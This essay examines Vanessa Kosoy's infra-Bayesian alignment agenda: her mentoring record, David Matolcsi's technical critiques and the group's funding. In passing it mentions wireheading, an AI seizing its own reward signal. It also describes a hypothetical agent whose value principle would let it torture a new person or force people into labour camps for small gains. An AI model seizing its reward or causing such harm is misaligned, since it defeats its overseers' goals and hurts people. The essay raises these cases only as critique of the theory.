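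We can't conclude much about Kosoy's mentoring from numbers this small. With one success in four, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from less than 1% to about 81%. The list also stops at December 2025 and leaves out work that people did privately or published elsewhere without a forum post. It doesn't show what Matolcsi, Malyasova and Gábor do now, and it would omit scholars who published nothing, even if they had stayed in touch with Kosoy and contributed to her work.

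Kosoy's figure is hard to compare with one for MATS as a whole. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* is based on a survey from early to mid-2024, answered by 72 alumni of the first four programmes (46%). Those programmes include Szucs's cohort but not Gábor's. People with successful careers in the field may have been more likely to reply. More importantly, MATS can count an alumnus who switches to another approach to alignment as a success, but for Kosoy's agenda that is a loss. A closer comparison is the extension phase after the winter of 2023–24, in which scholars continued their projects for nearly four months. MATS accepted 36 of the 63 scholars (57%) for it. But continuing a project for a few months is much easier than staying with a theory for years, so Kosoy's lower figure doesn't show that she did worse than other mentors.

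Szucs is the best evidence that her mentoring can work. His sprint project in February 2023 was about quantum logic, and a year later he published a 43-minute post that used infra-Bayesian physicalism to interpret quantum mechanics. The usual way to make decisions in a quantum world is to calculate a probability for each branch and minimise the expected loss. Szucs (Yegreg on the forum) explained to a reader that the resulting decision can depend on how the agent chooses to describe the world and divide it into branches. Physicalism instead defines the loss in terms of which computations are running, so the same loss can apply under different descriptions.

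When another reader credited infra-Bayesianism with this, Szucs corrected them. He wrote that the focus on computations was responsible, and that infra-Bayesianism is needed because an agent must stay uncertain about some computations, including its own source code. So he could explain why the theory had each of its parts, which many people who had read the introductions could not. It is less clear whether he had found the problem himself.

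Szucs already had a PhD in mathematics from Stanford, so Kosoy did not have to teach him how to do research. Malyasova also had a head start because she had helped test the Infra-Exercises before the MATS programme began. Selection may explain their results as much as training does. To separate the two, Kosoy would have to mentor some of the applicants who solved her entry problems and leave similar ones to work alone, which would be hard to justify with so few good applicants.

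### Szucs as a teacher

If Kosoy has to train every successor herself, the group can grow only as fast as her free time allows. A collaborator she has trained, and who can train others, would remove that limit. Szucs tried to train others in 2025 with an online course in learning theory, which he organised with Alex Flint of the Monastic Academy.

Szucs wrote a set of problems for an AI safety workshop in the summer of 2024. By the end of the workshop, the organisers had decided to design a course that would teach people what they needed to solve those problems. They realised it would be long, so they began with a six-week trial. In their announcement, signed as Gergely and Kōshin, they said they planned to go from classical learning theory to infra-Bayesianism eventually, but the trial covered only the early part.

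Participants needed roughly the skills of a university mathematics major, with or without the degree. Applicants submitted solutions to two problems, one fairly easy and one hard, so that the organisers could choose people of a similar level. Each week from mid-March to late April, participants had a one-hour lecture by Szucs, a one-hour discussion and about two hours of homework. The topics included bandits, decision processes and several ways to measure how much data a learner needs.

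Szucs and Flint built the course around the problem sets because, in their experience, these enabled people to use the material. They asked participants to commit to all six weeks. The course cost $200, but Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded refunds of $25 for each week attended and $50 for finishing. Anyone who completed the course got all their money back, while someone who left after two weeks lost $150.

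The course ran four hours a week for six weeks, and those 24 hours were enough for part of the "basics" on Kosoy's reading list. Szucs could clearly design and teach it, which saved Kosoy some work. But most of the material is standard learning theory, which a university lecturer with no knowledge of the agenda could have taught. Reading someone's half-finished work on the agenda and telling them whether it is worth continuing is the hardest part of Kosoy's job to replace, and the course did not test whether Szucs could do it.

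The course began to work as a step towards Kosoy's mentoring. One reader interested in the summer programme she had planned for 2025 wanted to take the course before deciding whether to apply. But Szucs had left the agenda by mid-2025, and the organisers have said they have no plans for another round.

The recordings came out on 1 October 2025 with the homework and lecture notes. Kosoy (2025), in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers*, recommended them to people who want to work on the agenda and need the background. Viewers can then go on to her MATS lectures, although those have poor sound and leave out infra-Bayesian physicalism. The videos preserve some of the teaching after the teacher has left, but they can't give students feedback on drafts.

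### Mentoring in 2026

Kosoy moved her mentoring to PIBBSS in 2025 and offered places there again for the summer of 2026. She was looking for much the same people as before, typically doctoral students or postdocs who had already proved original theorems. The projects were similar, and fellows again had to choose from her list. The main difference was that exceptional fellows might get a further paid fellowship at CORAL, if it had the money. There is no sign yet that anyone has taken one up.

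That extra fellowship addresses the biggest weakness of the earlier programmes, their short length. A doctoral student usually has several years with a supervisor, while a MATS scholar had about ten weeks. In early 2024, MATS scholars reported an average gain of 1.93 points out of 10 in breadth of knowledge but only 1.35 in research taste. These are self-estimates, and few of the scholars worked with Kosoy, but the results fit the idea that judgement develops more slowly than knowledge.

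A founder needs little time to find out who might be worth training for longer. Suppose each scholar needs two hours a week for ten weeks, the median that MATS scholars reported, and one in four continues. Kosoy would then spend 80 hours, or two working weeks, for each person who stays. The larger commitment comes afterwards, when that person needs a salary and regular comments on their work for perhaps two more years. Nearly all MATS mentors (95%) said that time spent on an additional scholar would have come out of their own projects, and Kosoy's projects are most of the agenda.

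She has also had trouble filling the places she could offer. She described interest in her planned 2025 programme as modest and asked people who had decided against it what had held them back. She had earlier planned to bring researchers to Israel for a short internship, but postponed it indefinitely when war broke out in 2023. In-person work might have helped, since nearly all of her mentoring has been online, but it would have reached only people already keen enough to travel.

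Matolcsi's case is the clearest reason, among the people Kosoy has mentored, to doubt that more training would be enough. He learned the theory well enough to publish mathematics on it and write a prize-winning introduction to it, but he ended up mostly critical of it.

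## The view that the theory has delivered too little to attract mathematicians

David Matolcsi spent about three and a half months at MATS studying infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy as his mentor, then advised newcomers to look for other directions. He thought the theory had too few proven results for how hard it was to learn, that one branch had an unacceptable moral consequence, and that the first dangerous AI systems would not be much like the ideal agents it describes. If he was right, a mathematician could have good reasons to work on something else even with a perfect explanation of the theory and plenty of Kosoy's time.

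Matolcsi, who came from pure mathematics, published a long review in February 2023, near the end of his fellowship. He wrote that he was still nowhere near understanding the theory in detail. He added that, according to Kosoy, only three people fully understood the 2020 series. When a reader asked who the third was, besides Kosoy and Appel, the reply linked to Matolcsi's profile.

### Many definitions, few theorems

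The posts begin with a list of problems and continue with pages of formulas, so Matolcsi at first assumed that the formulas solved most of the problems. But he found mainly definitions and conjectures. He wanted to see useful properties proved for infra-Bayesian agents but false or unproved for AIXI, and he found very few. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal Bayesian agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. The table shows how Matolcsi thought infra-Bayesianism handled AIXI's main weaknesses.

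| Weakness of AIXI | Matolcsi's verdict on infra-Bayesianism in 2023 |
|---|---|
| No computer can calculate its prior, and it learns extremely slowly | Not addressed yet |
| It has no good way to deal with traps | Not addressed, and would need a separate theory |
| The true environment may not be among its hypotheses | An improvement, but of unclear size |
| Its guarantees fail in games against agents like itself | Only very early results |
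| It has trouble with Newcomb-like problems | Handled well |

Matolcsi acknowledged that Kosoy had never promised to fix all of these with one theory. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that the theory was originally meant to deal with the third row. Matolcsi also thought that two people had achieved a good deal in a few years on such hard problems. But a newcomer choosing a topic has to consider what a theory can already do, and he saw little reason to prefer this one beyond Kosoy's hunch that it was the right approach.

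He therefore suggested that newcomers choose a problem about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and try to solve it in their own way before reading Kosoy's solution. He regretted not having spent at least a few weeks on this himself. He thought that most people would fail but would then better understand why Kosoy had made her choices, and that a few might find a framework in which progress was easier. This is sensible advice for an individual, but anyone who succeeded would probably create another agenda built by one person.

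Even the success in the last row was disputed. A commenter argued that the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent an infinite reward whenever the predictor is wrong, only returns the answer that its designer put in, and that if we want the agent to ignore some cases, we could just cross them out. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory do without the trick, and that the real test is whether an agent can learn. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent copes with Newcomb's original problem when it faces the problem repeatedly, but it does not reach the best possible reward in every repeated game of this type. An infra-Bayesian agent provably does, as long as its rewards don't depend on what it would do in situations that never arise. This is the kind of result Matolcsi was looking for. The commenter was not convinced, and decided that studying the theory was not worthwhile because their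 philosophical differences were too large.

### A low-regret policy that always fails

Matolcsi published a technical companion to the review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). It explains what can go wrong when an agent has low regret in every environment it considers but finds itself in a different one.

Suppose an agent can choose a good action, which has a loss of 0, or a bad action, which has a loss of 1. After each choice it sees a 0 or a 1, which does not affect its loss. The agent considers only bandit environments, where the probability of seeing a 1 depends only on the action it has just taken. Its policy is to start with the bad action and repeat it for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. Once the pattern breaks, it takes the good action forever.

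In a bandit environment, the pattern soon breaks. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the probability that the agent is still taking the bad action halves at each step, so its regret is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2)

This is about 0.02 when γ is 0.99, and it goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Other bandits make little difference, because if a 1 has probability p, the next 0 and 1 fit the pattern with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The policy therefore counts as having learned the whole class. But in an environment where the observations alternate, it takes the bad action forever and has a regret of 1, the worst possible.

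Matolcsi admitted that this policy looks contrived and that training would probably not produce it. But a guarantee is supposed to rule out such policies, and low regret does not. Adding more environments to the class only partly fixes this. If the agent also considers simple machines with a few hidden states, one of them will produce the alternating sequence. The policy can then have the same flaw for another regular sequence that none of the machines produces. Matolcsi's example is a sequence that marks the square-free numbers, which are those not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4, 9 or 25. Nature might well produce such a regular sequence, whereas it would be very unlikely to match a random one.

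A stricter standard requires the single best policy for a given prior. This can rule out some of these failures, but Matolcsi found that such an agent can still fail if its prior is strange. In his example, the observations spell out messages in Morse code promising a large reward if the agent keeps taking the bad action. Each promise is false, and is followed by a new message containing an apology and another promise. An agent whose prior gives enough weight to the promises can keep taking the bad action for much of its life.

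Bayesian agents with a more natural prior do better than the case for infra-Bayesianism might suggest. As an example of a regularity worth learning, Diffractor and Kosoy gave a sequence in which every other bit is 0. Matolcsi pointed out that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had studied this case in 2011. They proved that if a predictor uses AIXI's kind of prior, which favours simple programs, the probability it gives to 0 on the even bits approaches 1, whatever the other bits are. So an ideal Bayesian can already learn the regularity, although no computer could run this predictor. Matolcsi still thought that a good theory of learning should make such a result obvious rather than difficult. It was also still an open question whether the predictor would learn the right probability if the even bits were 0 only most of the time.

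### How far partial descriptions help

An infra-Bayesian agent can have the same flaw, but a fairly simple law can remove it. To see this in numbers, suppose that each 1 the agent sees now costs it 3, and that the bad action still costs 1. The flawed policy takes the bad action for as long as the 1s fall exactly on the square-free positions. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free, so on that sequence the policy loses an average of about

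0.61 × 3 + 1 ≈ 2.82

per step. If the agent's only law allows any sequence at all, the worst case for a good policy is an endless run of 1s, which costs 3 per step. The flaw does not make the worst case any worse, so the policy's regret stays close to 0.

Suppose a law makes every fourth and every ninth bit 0 and leaves the others free. Two-thirds of positions are not divisible by 4 or 9, so an agent that always takes the good action loses at most 2 per step. The flawed policy can still lose 2.82 per step, because the square-free sequence obeys this law. The policy's regret under the law is therefore at least 0.82. No policy that learns the law can have this flaw, even though the law only partly describes the sequence.

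The hope is that an agent could store a manageable set of such laws, and that any environment it was likely to meet would be close enough to one of them. Matolcsi thought this was promising but did not know how much detail the laws would need, and suspected it would be far too much. He judged the guarantees anyone could prove in general environments to be "pretty weak", although he thought the theory might be getting closer to the right question. Kosoy was more hopeful. Because deep learning uses simple algorithms and works in many domains, she thought its success probably had a mathematical reason, namely a prior that is both rich and practical to compute with.

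Matolcsi illustrated the remaining gap with a hot stove. An agent has learned that touching the stove burns its hand, and it expects everything its laws don't cover to go as badly as possible, as if an opponent controlled it. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If these surprises are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, its laws can't explain them, because an opponent would lose more by allowing them than it could gain by tricking the agent into touching the stove. The guarantee then no longer rules out touching the stove.

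One fix would be a law limiting the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove, but the average has to be taken over some period. If that period is a fixed number of steps, a long enough run of bad luck will break the law. If it is the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on the discount γ, which the definition of learnability does not allow.

Kosoy replied that an agent has to explore, and that early chemists must also have looked foolish to people who did not know what they might discover. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished exploring and been burned many times. Kosoy agreed that a regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but she expected natural learning algorithms to do it only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. She then proposed a stricter requirement, that an agent settle on a policy that stays optimal after a little noise is added.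 She later withdrew this version because two laws can both be true while no single policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that such an agent might sometimes have to touch the stove. Matolcsi had thus shown that low regret does not guarantee sensible behaviour, and Kosoy did not have a definition that solved the problem.

### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi objected most strongly to infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's values depend on which computations are running in the universe. Under the monotonicity principle in the original version, no computation can have a value below zero, so an agent can never regard anything as worse than nothing. Such an agent would create a new person and torture them for a hundred years if doing so got a child an ice cream.

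One reader of Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) had gathered that the principle was important and problematic, and asked for an explanation without symbols. Matolcsi wrote one in April 2023. His explanation needs a moral assumption that he and Kosoy share, that the moral weight of an identical experience grows more slowly than the number of times it is run. Suppose the badness of N identical copies of a torture is √N. The first copy adds 1 to the total, but one more copy after a million adds only about 0.0005.

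An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it can't see. It therefore acts as if the hidden parts of the universe were already full of copies of this torture, so it treats one more as making things almost no worse. It also acts as if they contained no copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because those would be good, so the ice cream keeps its full value. Matolcsi argued that this problem affects infra-Bayesianism in general, not only physicalism.

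Kosoy disagreed about how general the argument is. It works only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. She had assumed this in physicalism because it made hypotheses behave well when an agent refines its picture of what the world is made of. She conjectured that this would matter for learning, but did not know whether it was necessary.

About a year after publishing physicalism, Kosoy called the apparent conflict between the principle and human preferences the strongest objection to it, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. One defence is that the reachable universe is probably finite, so an agent that creates suffering uses up room it could have filled with happiness. Matolcsi replied that the agent might still force everyone on Earth into labour camps if this let it start colonising space a little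 sooner. Kosoy stressed that nobody should build a powerful AI on her current assumptions, and that she was only suggesting what to investigate.

Matolcsi concluded that physicalism was basically a failed framework, even though he found its questions more interesting than those of the rest of the theory. He did not look closely at the alignment protocol now called Physicalist Superimitation because it would use a physicalist agent. The principle thus deterred one of the few people qualified to study the protocol from doing so.

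Another reader criticised the theory's pessimism for a different reason. An agent that always assumes the worst about changes it does not understand could miss improvements when things are already terrible. Random changes usually make a city or a human body worse, so it makes sense to be wary of the unknown. But someone scoring below 20% on a test with five options per question would do better by guessing, and meteorites landing on a minefield would make it safer.

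Two years later, Kosoy's spouse, Marcus Ogren, published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which gives a way to do without the principle. A physicalist hypothesis describes which answers to each calculation are compatible with the physical world. If the world is compatible only with 7 × 9 = 63, the calculation is running somewhere, perhaps because someone has typed it into a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. If the world would be the same whether the answer were 16 or 42, the calculation is not running.

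The original method for turning beliefs about physics into such hypotheses always included the possibility that every calculation was running. An agent that prepares for the worst must then allow that all possible suffering is already happening. Ogren's version starts with the possibilities in which as little is running as the agent's beliefs allow. The agent can then believe that a particular program is not running and that starting it would make things worse.

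The new version has lost the useful property that learning more narrows down an agent's possibilities without adding any. Suppose there is one possible physical world and one calculation, whose answer is either 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the answer becomes certain that the calculation is not running. If it then learns that the answer is 1, it concludes that the calculation is running, which it had ruled out. Kosoy had kept the monotonicity principle because of how hypotheses behave when an agent refines its picture of the world. That may not be quite the same property, but the example suggests her concern was reasonable.

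Ogren credits Kosoy with all the mathematics, so his post doesn't show an independent contributor repairing the theory. He also considers the biggest remaining gap to be the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents. Nobody has defined a suitable kind of regret for them, and without regret bounds there is little prospect of proving such an agent safe.

### Ideal agents and real AI systems

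Matolcsi's doubts about the theory's relevance would remain even if Kosoy solved all its mathematical problems. He used chess to explain the case for studying ideal agents. We know little about how Garry Kasparov's brain or the neural network of the program AlphaZero chooses a move, but both roughly approximate minimax, a procedure that plays chess perfectly by considering every possible continuation. We can prove that minimax would not fall for a scholar's mate, a simple four-move checkmate, so we expect that Kasparov and AlphaZero would not either. A theory of ideal agents might allow similar predictions about powerful AI.

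Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous systems would be close enough to the ideal for this to work. Napoleon could be called a rough approximation of an ideal agent, since he had goals and sometimes changed his mind when the evidence changed. Perhaps he was closer to an infra-Bayesian agent than to a Bayesian one. Knowing this would not have helped the British generals predict his movements, or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful. Matolcsi expected early transformative AI to be a similar but stranger collection of messy heuristics.

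In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy described three ways the theory could help. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning and combine it with her theory of agents. They might use her theory to design new algorithms that they understand from the start. Or they might reason by analogy, as engineers did when they based deep Q-learning on a simpler method that had a mathematical theory. She also warned that people who only extrapolate from experiments can miss a sudden change in behaviour until it is too late.

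The first two would require major advances. The third needs less, but an analogy with a provably safe agent gives much weaker assurance than the theorem Kosoy wants. All three also need time. Kosoy thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably several decades away, while Matolcsi expected it to arrive before anyone had a training method they properly understood. A mathematician who expects such AI within a few years has little reason to spend a year learning the theory.

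Better explanations cannot settle this kind of disagreement. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, tried to explain her programme to readers with very little mathematics. He called her "a deep fountain of knowledge and insights" but had trouble understanding parts of her view, which he attributed partly to how she explained it and partly to differences in their underlying assumptions. His first example of these differences was how they each think about wireheading, where an AI takes control of its own reward signal, and ontological crises, where an AI's values stop making sense after it revises its picture of the world. He said he had low confidence in the whole assessment.

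Doubts about ideal agents apply to every agenda that studies them, so they can't explain why someone would choose another theory of ideal agents over Kosoy's. They do help explain why Matolcsi planned to look at other approaches first instead of trying to fix physicalism.

Some evidence for the theory does not depend on how many theorems it has. Kosoy developed physicalism mainly because AIXI treats its observations as more fundamental than the laws of physics. This can lead it to take seriously the idea that a constant of nature will double if every pixel in its camera turns the same colour. Ogren argues that the same framework also deals with rewards the agent can't observe and with what it means for two agents to have the same values, and that an arbitrary solution to AIXI's problem would be unlikely to do this. Matolcsi made a similar point about ontological crises and counted it as a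 sign that Kosoy might be on the right track.

### New theorems since 2023

Matolcsi ended his review by hoping that someone would check the theory's progress after a year or two, to see whether there were more results, whether anyone understood performance guarantees better, and whether physicalism could do without the monotonicity principle. The first two questions concern regret, and Ogren's post largely answers the third.

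One of the simplest theorems was already available in 2023, and it is a good guide to what the later papers add. In an infra-bandit, each action has a credal set of distributions over what the agent will see. At every step, an opponent who knows the agent's policy chooses one distribution from the set for the action taken. The theorem states that for any class H of infra-bandits, there are policies πᵧ such that

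Reg(πᵧ, Λ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every law Λ in H

The proof uses a very simple policy, which takes the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them. Let v be the loss that the best action guarantees under the true law. As the agent keeps trying the best action, its average loss from that action will settle at v or below, whatever the opponent does. If another action's average loss rises above v, the agent switches. Its overall average loss therefore can't stay above v.

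This theorem answers the objection that an agent preparing for the worst could never learn anything. It holds even if the opponent behaves well for a while to teach the agent a false lesson. But it does not show how quickly the agent learns, and the agent's actions in an infra-bandit have no lasting consequences. Kosoy also proved that agents can learn laws with finitely many hidden states, provided that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out traps.

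Later papers give explicit bounds. Matolcsi described the bounds in Kosoy's then-unpublished work on infra-bandits as similar to those for ordinary bandits. That work became the thesis Kosoy posted in 2024, and a paper on imprecise bandits followed in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper from the same year covers a much broader range of decision problems. Kosoy's "Ambiguous Online Learning" and a 2026 paper on sequence prediction continue the programme in prediction theory.

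Describing infra-Bayesianism as mostly definitions and conjectures is therefore no longer fair. A mathematician who wants to prove publishable theorems has much better reasons to consider it than Matolcsi had in 2023. But the problem with the hot stove remains, since a policy can satisfy a regret bound and still behave strangely when things go unexpectedly well. The agenda also still lacks a theory of traps, and nobody has shown which laws an agent would need in the real world.

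The theory has also advanced unevenly, most where it is closest to existing learning theory and least in physicalism, which Kosoy's alignment protocol depends on. In the year after publishing her work on physicalism, she worked mostly on regret bounds for bandits and made little headway on physicalism's open problems. Someone who joins to work on alignment could spend years on the learning theory and never reach physicalism.

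### Who can judge a theory this difficult

Learning infra-Bayesianism well enough to judge it takes months, and few people will spend that time unless they already expect it to be worthwhile. Anyone who becomes disillusioned can then leave, which makes those who remain even less typical. We would therefore expect the people who know the theory best to think highly of it whether or not it is any good.

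People can also join for reasons unrelated to the theory's promise. Matolcsi applied because it was the approach to alignment closest to his training, and he met other pure mathematicians who had done the same. He later compared himself to a man with a hammer looking for nails, but he thought Kosoy really considered the mathematics the best way forward. If many newcomers arrive for his reason, some will learn the theory, find that they do not share her beliefs about AI, and leave. A founder could easily mistake their departure for a failure of teaching.

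Departures may be only weak evidence against the theory, because people also leave for better pay, other interests or a degree they have to finish. Of about six MATS scholars who worked with Kosoy, one seems to have continued with the agenda for long. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose each scholar would have a 60% chance of staying if the theory were promising and a 20% chance if it were not. This result would then be about 11 times as likely with an unpromising theory. If the chances were 25% and 15%, it would be only about 1.1 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. The reasons people give for leaving are therefore more informative than the number who leave.

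Matolcsi's criticism is especially useful because he gave his reasons in detail, had invested enough time to have some motive for liking the theory, and had no job on the agenda to protect. However, he did not claim to understand everything, and others who learned as much and left may have had quite different reasons.

Outsiders can judge only part of the theory. Acceptance at a learning theory conference is good evidence that a regret bound is sound, but it does not show that the result will help with alignment. Physicalism gets even less outside scrutiny. LessWrong lists no comments on Ogren's post, which addressed what Kosoy had called the strongest objection to physicalism.

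A funder who wanted a better answer could pay three mathematicians to study the theory for three months and publish their conclusions, favorable or not. The reviewers could write down their expectations before starting, so that readers could see how much the work had changed their minds. At the winter 2023–24 MATS stipend, this would cost $43,200, less than the prize money that ALTER never paid out.

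## The view that lack of money keeps the group small

Kosoy has long thought that the agenda would advance faster with more people. In her 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she judged its progress good for the hours people had put in, though most of the work remained. She planned to spend considerable effort on "getting more researchers on board". By 2025 she wrote that many research directions were ready for people to start on in parallel. If she is right, the agenda mainly lacks paid researchers.

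Her list of possible projects for newcomers in 2025 supports the claim about parallel work. Two of its nine examples were to extend a central construction of physicalism to infinite spaces and to find out which ways of making decisions with credal sets an agent can learn. Two people could work on these without waiting for each other. But anyone who took on such a project would first have to learn the basics, so a funder would have to pay for some months of study as well as the research.

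### The cancelled programme of 2025

On 16 February 2025, Kosoy asked on the forum who would be interested in a mentorship programme that summer. She expected to accept two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. Applicants had to have proved non-trivial original theorems and be at least considering a long-term career in alignment, but they did not need formal credentials. She also hoped they would have a publication or preprint. They would receive a test with several mathematical problems in April and hear the result in early May.

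The programme would run from 31 May to 31 August. Participants would get a stipend, weekly video calls with Kosoy and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe, with free travel and lodging. The best would become "prime candidates" for further grants or positions that she would try to create. She had yet to raise the money for those positions and could not guarantee anyone a job.

Kosoy later added a note that the programme would not run that year for lack of funding, and suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to PIBBSS. The cancellation is the clearest evidence that a lack of money has limited the group, because she had a plan, a list of projects and time set aside for mentoring.

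The missing sum was probably small, about $35,000 to $70,000. At the $4,800 a month that MATS scholars received in early 2024, three months' stipends for two to four people would have cost $28,800 to $57,600. The rest of the estimate is an assumed workshop cost of $3,000 per person. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that also funds other people's work, had earlier paid a similar monthly rate, £9,600 for a three-month project by Lukas Holter Melgaard to summarise infra-Bayesianism.

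Timing may explain part of the failure. Kosoy was still working out the funding when she announced the programme, 15 weeks before it was due to start. A funder that makes grants once or twice a year could have liked the plan but been unable to pay in time.

The agenda probably lost less than one full collaborator to the cancellation, which is still a lot for a group of two. Kosoy mentored Matthias Mayer through PIBBSS that year, so if he was her only fellow, she trained one to three fewer people than she had planned. Of her four MATS scholars who published work on the theory, one stayed. At that rate, one to three more trainees would have produced 0.25 to 0.75 lasting collaborators on average.

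### The request for a third researcher

Kosoy's other appeal that year was on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to fund. She wanted to hire and train a third researcher for CORAL, and asked for about a year's salary, employment costs, overheads and conference travel. The appeal received no donations or comments.

The request is undated, but she probably posted it by late April 2025, because a copy of Manifund's front page from about then lists a project of hers on the mathematical theory of bounded agents. She did not list Szucs as part of the team in the request, so if that date is right, he must have been about to leave while he was still teaching his course on learning theory. The two appeals would also have failed within a few months of each other.

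CORAL did have money for the people it already employed. Kosoy put its spending over the preceding year at about $400,000, from five sources:

- Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)
- a donor lottery managed by the charity Effective Ventures, in which donors pool their money and a randomly drawn winner decides where it goes
- the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many grants to individual researchers
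- MIRI
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and other donors

The Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI paid Kosoy directly rather than the group. If the $400,000 supported three people, each cost about $133,000, so a new researcher would have cost roughly two to four times as much as the summer programme. Some of the earlier funding sources were also hard to rely on, because a lottery winner may never win again and MIRI has turned from technical research towards policy and public communication.

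CORAL's funding has since become more secure. In mid-2025 ALTER reported that the group had received "new and additional support". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $140,000 for CORAL that year, including $50,000 already awarded. ARIA has closed the project that Kosoy ran at ALTER, listed in its *Safeguarded AI*, but its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists an active grant to her at CORAL for the learning-theoretic agenda. By mid-2026, ALTER expected money from ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the foundation Open Philanthropy to cover Kosoy's salary and her research team until about the end of 2027.

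The AISI money may have come from the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in July 2025 with ARIA among its backers. If it did, the grant was between £50,000 and £1 million, the range given in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The grant would also be a sign of expert confidence. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and chose 60 after expert reviewers examined the full proposals. CORAL may not be able to get another grant like this soon, because AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026.

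CORAL has support until the end of 2027, so it can offer someone more than a few months' work. Only Kosoy and Appel are publicly known to be on the team so far, though the new grants may not cover anyone else. If CORAL has money for a third researcher and still hasn't found one by the end of 2027, lack of money will be a much weaker explanation for the group's small size.

### Money, confidence and attention

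When an appeal raises no money, that result alone doesn't show why donors didn't give. One donor might never have seen Kosoy's request, another might have already spent the year's budget, and a third might have read the request carefully and concluded that the theory was a dead end. Funders seldom publish their reasons for turning people down, and none seems to have done so for CORAL.

One grantmaker, Oliver Habryka, did explain why he supported Kosoy. His write-up in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report covers a $100,000 grant to her, the largest in that regular round. He had not managed to understand her agenda fully, so he relied mainly on referees. Some were at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and others worked independently. Almost all of them thought the agenda was worth pursuing and that Kosoy should have the money, though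 not all considered it the most promising direction in alignment. Habryka also knew some of her other research and her criticism of other people's work. He was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round, partly because he had struggled to find alignment researchers who excited him.

A funder can support the agenda without understanding it, but then relies on the few people who understand it well enough to give a reference. Researchers at MIRI vouched for Kosoy in 2020, she was a research associate there by early 2021, and MIRI later became one of her funders. CORAL's five funding sources may therefore not represent five independent judgements of the theory.

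The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations give some idea of how much other funders valued her work. The fund asked twelve evaluators to estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. Evaluators on two of its three tracks supported CORAL. The fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL, $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth and $593,000 for the mathematician Sam Eisenstat's programme, so theoretical work led by one person could attract considerably more than CORAL did. The fund did not give its reasons, and the amounts also depend on what each applicant asked for and what other money it had. CORAL's $140,000 would have covered about a third of its previous annual spending. Evaluators might have chosen such a sum if they wanted the group to survive but doubted that it should grow, or if they expected someone else to pay the rest.

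Funders may also prefer to support mentoring through specialist organisations. The same round recommended about $1 million for PIBBSS, though nearly all of it was a pledge to match other people's donations.

*Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA* was another Manifund appeal, for full-time work on a better measure of how simple a hypothesis is. The work did not depend on Kosoy. The usual theoretical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces something, and no computer can calculate it in general. The project attracted no bids. The applicant had chosen their own problem, which is what the agenda most needs people to do, but they described years of study and programming rather than earlier theorems, so a donor who had never met them would have had little evidence for judging their ability.

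A general shortage of money was a plausible explanation for Kosoy's difficulties in early 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. CORAL's budget was equal to about 3% of that amount.

In 2026, lack of money is a much weaker explanation for the group's small size. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected its main partner alone to provide about $1 billion for AI grants that year. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a single grant for rigorous alignment research, worth 400 times CORAL's annual spending in 2024–25. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the grant on to researchers elsewhere, so CORAL might benefit.

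Coefficient Giving's staff point instead to a shortage of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they explain that they had to close one call for proposals because they lacked the staff to run it alongside other work. This shortage is especially bad for a theory that takes months to learn, such as infra-Bayesianism. A grantmaker with hundreds of applications can't study the theory to judge one of them, and may pass over that application without forming a view of the theory. CORAL could then be short of money even if the field has plenty.

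### Doing the research at a university

A university is another possible source of money and people. Kosoy is already a doctoral student at the Technion, in the group of the learning theorist Shay Moran. Her colleagues there know what regret and learnability are, so she can explain a new result without first teaching them the basics. Journals and conferences also send her papers to reviewers with no stake in the agenda, who can find mistakes that its few experts have missed.

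The greatest benefit would come after Kosoy finished her degree and found a post that let her supervise doctoral students, which doctoral students themselves seldom do. A professor can supervise them for years, and universities and research councils often pay at least part of the cost. Kosoy still needs grants to live on, since she receives her salary through ALTER.

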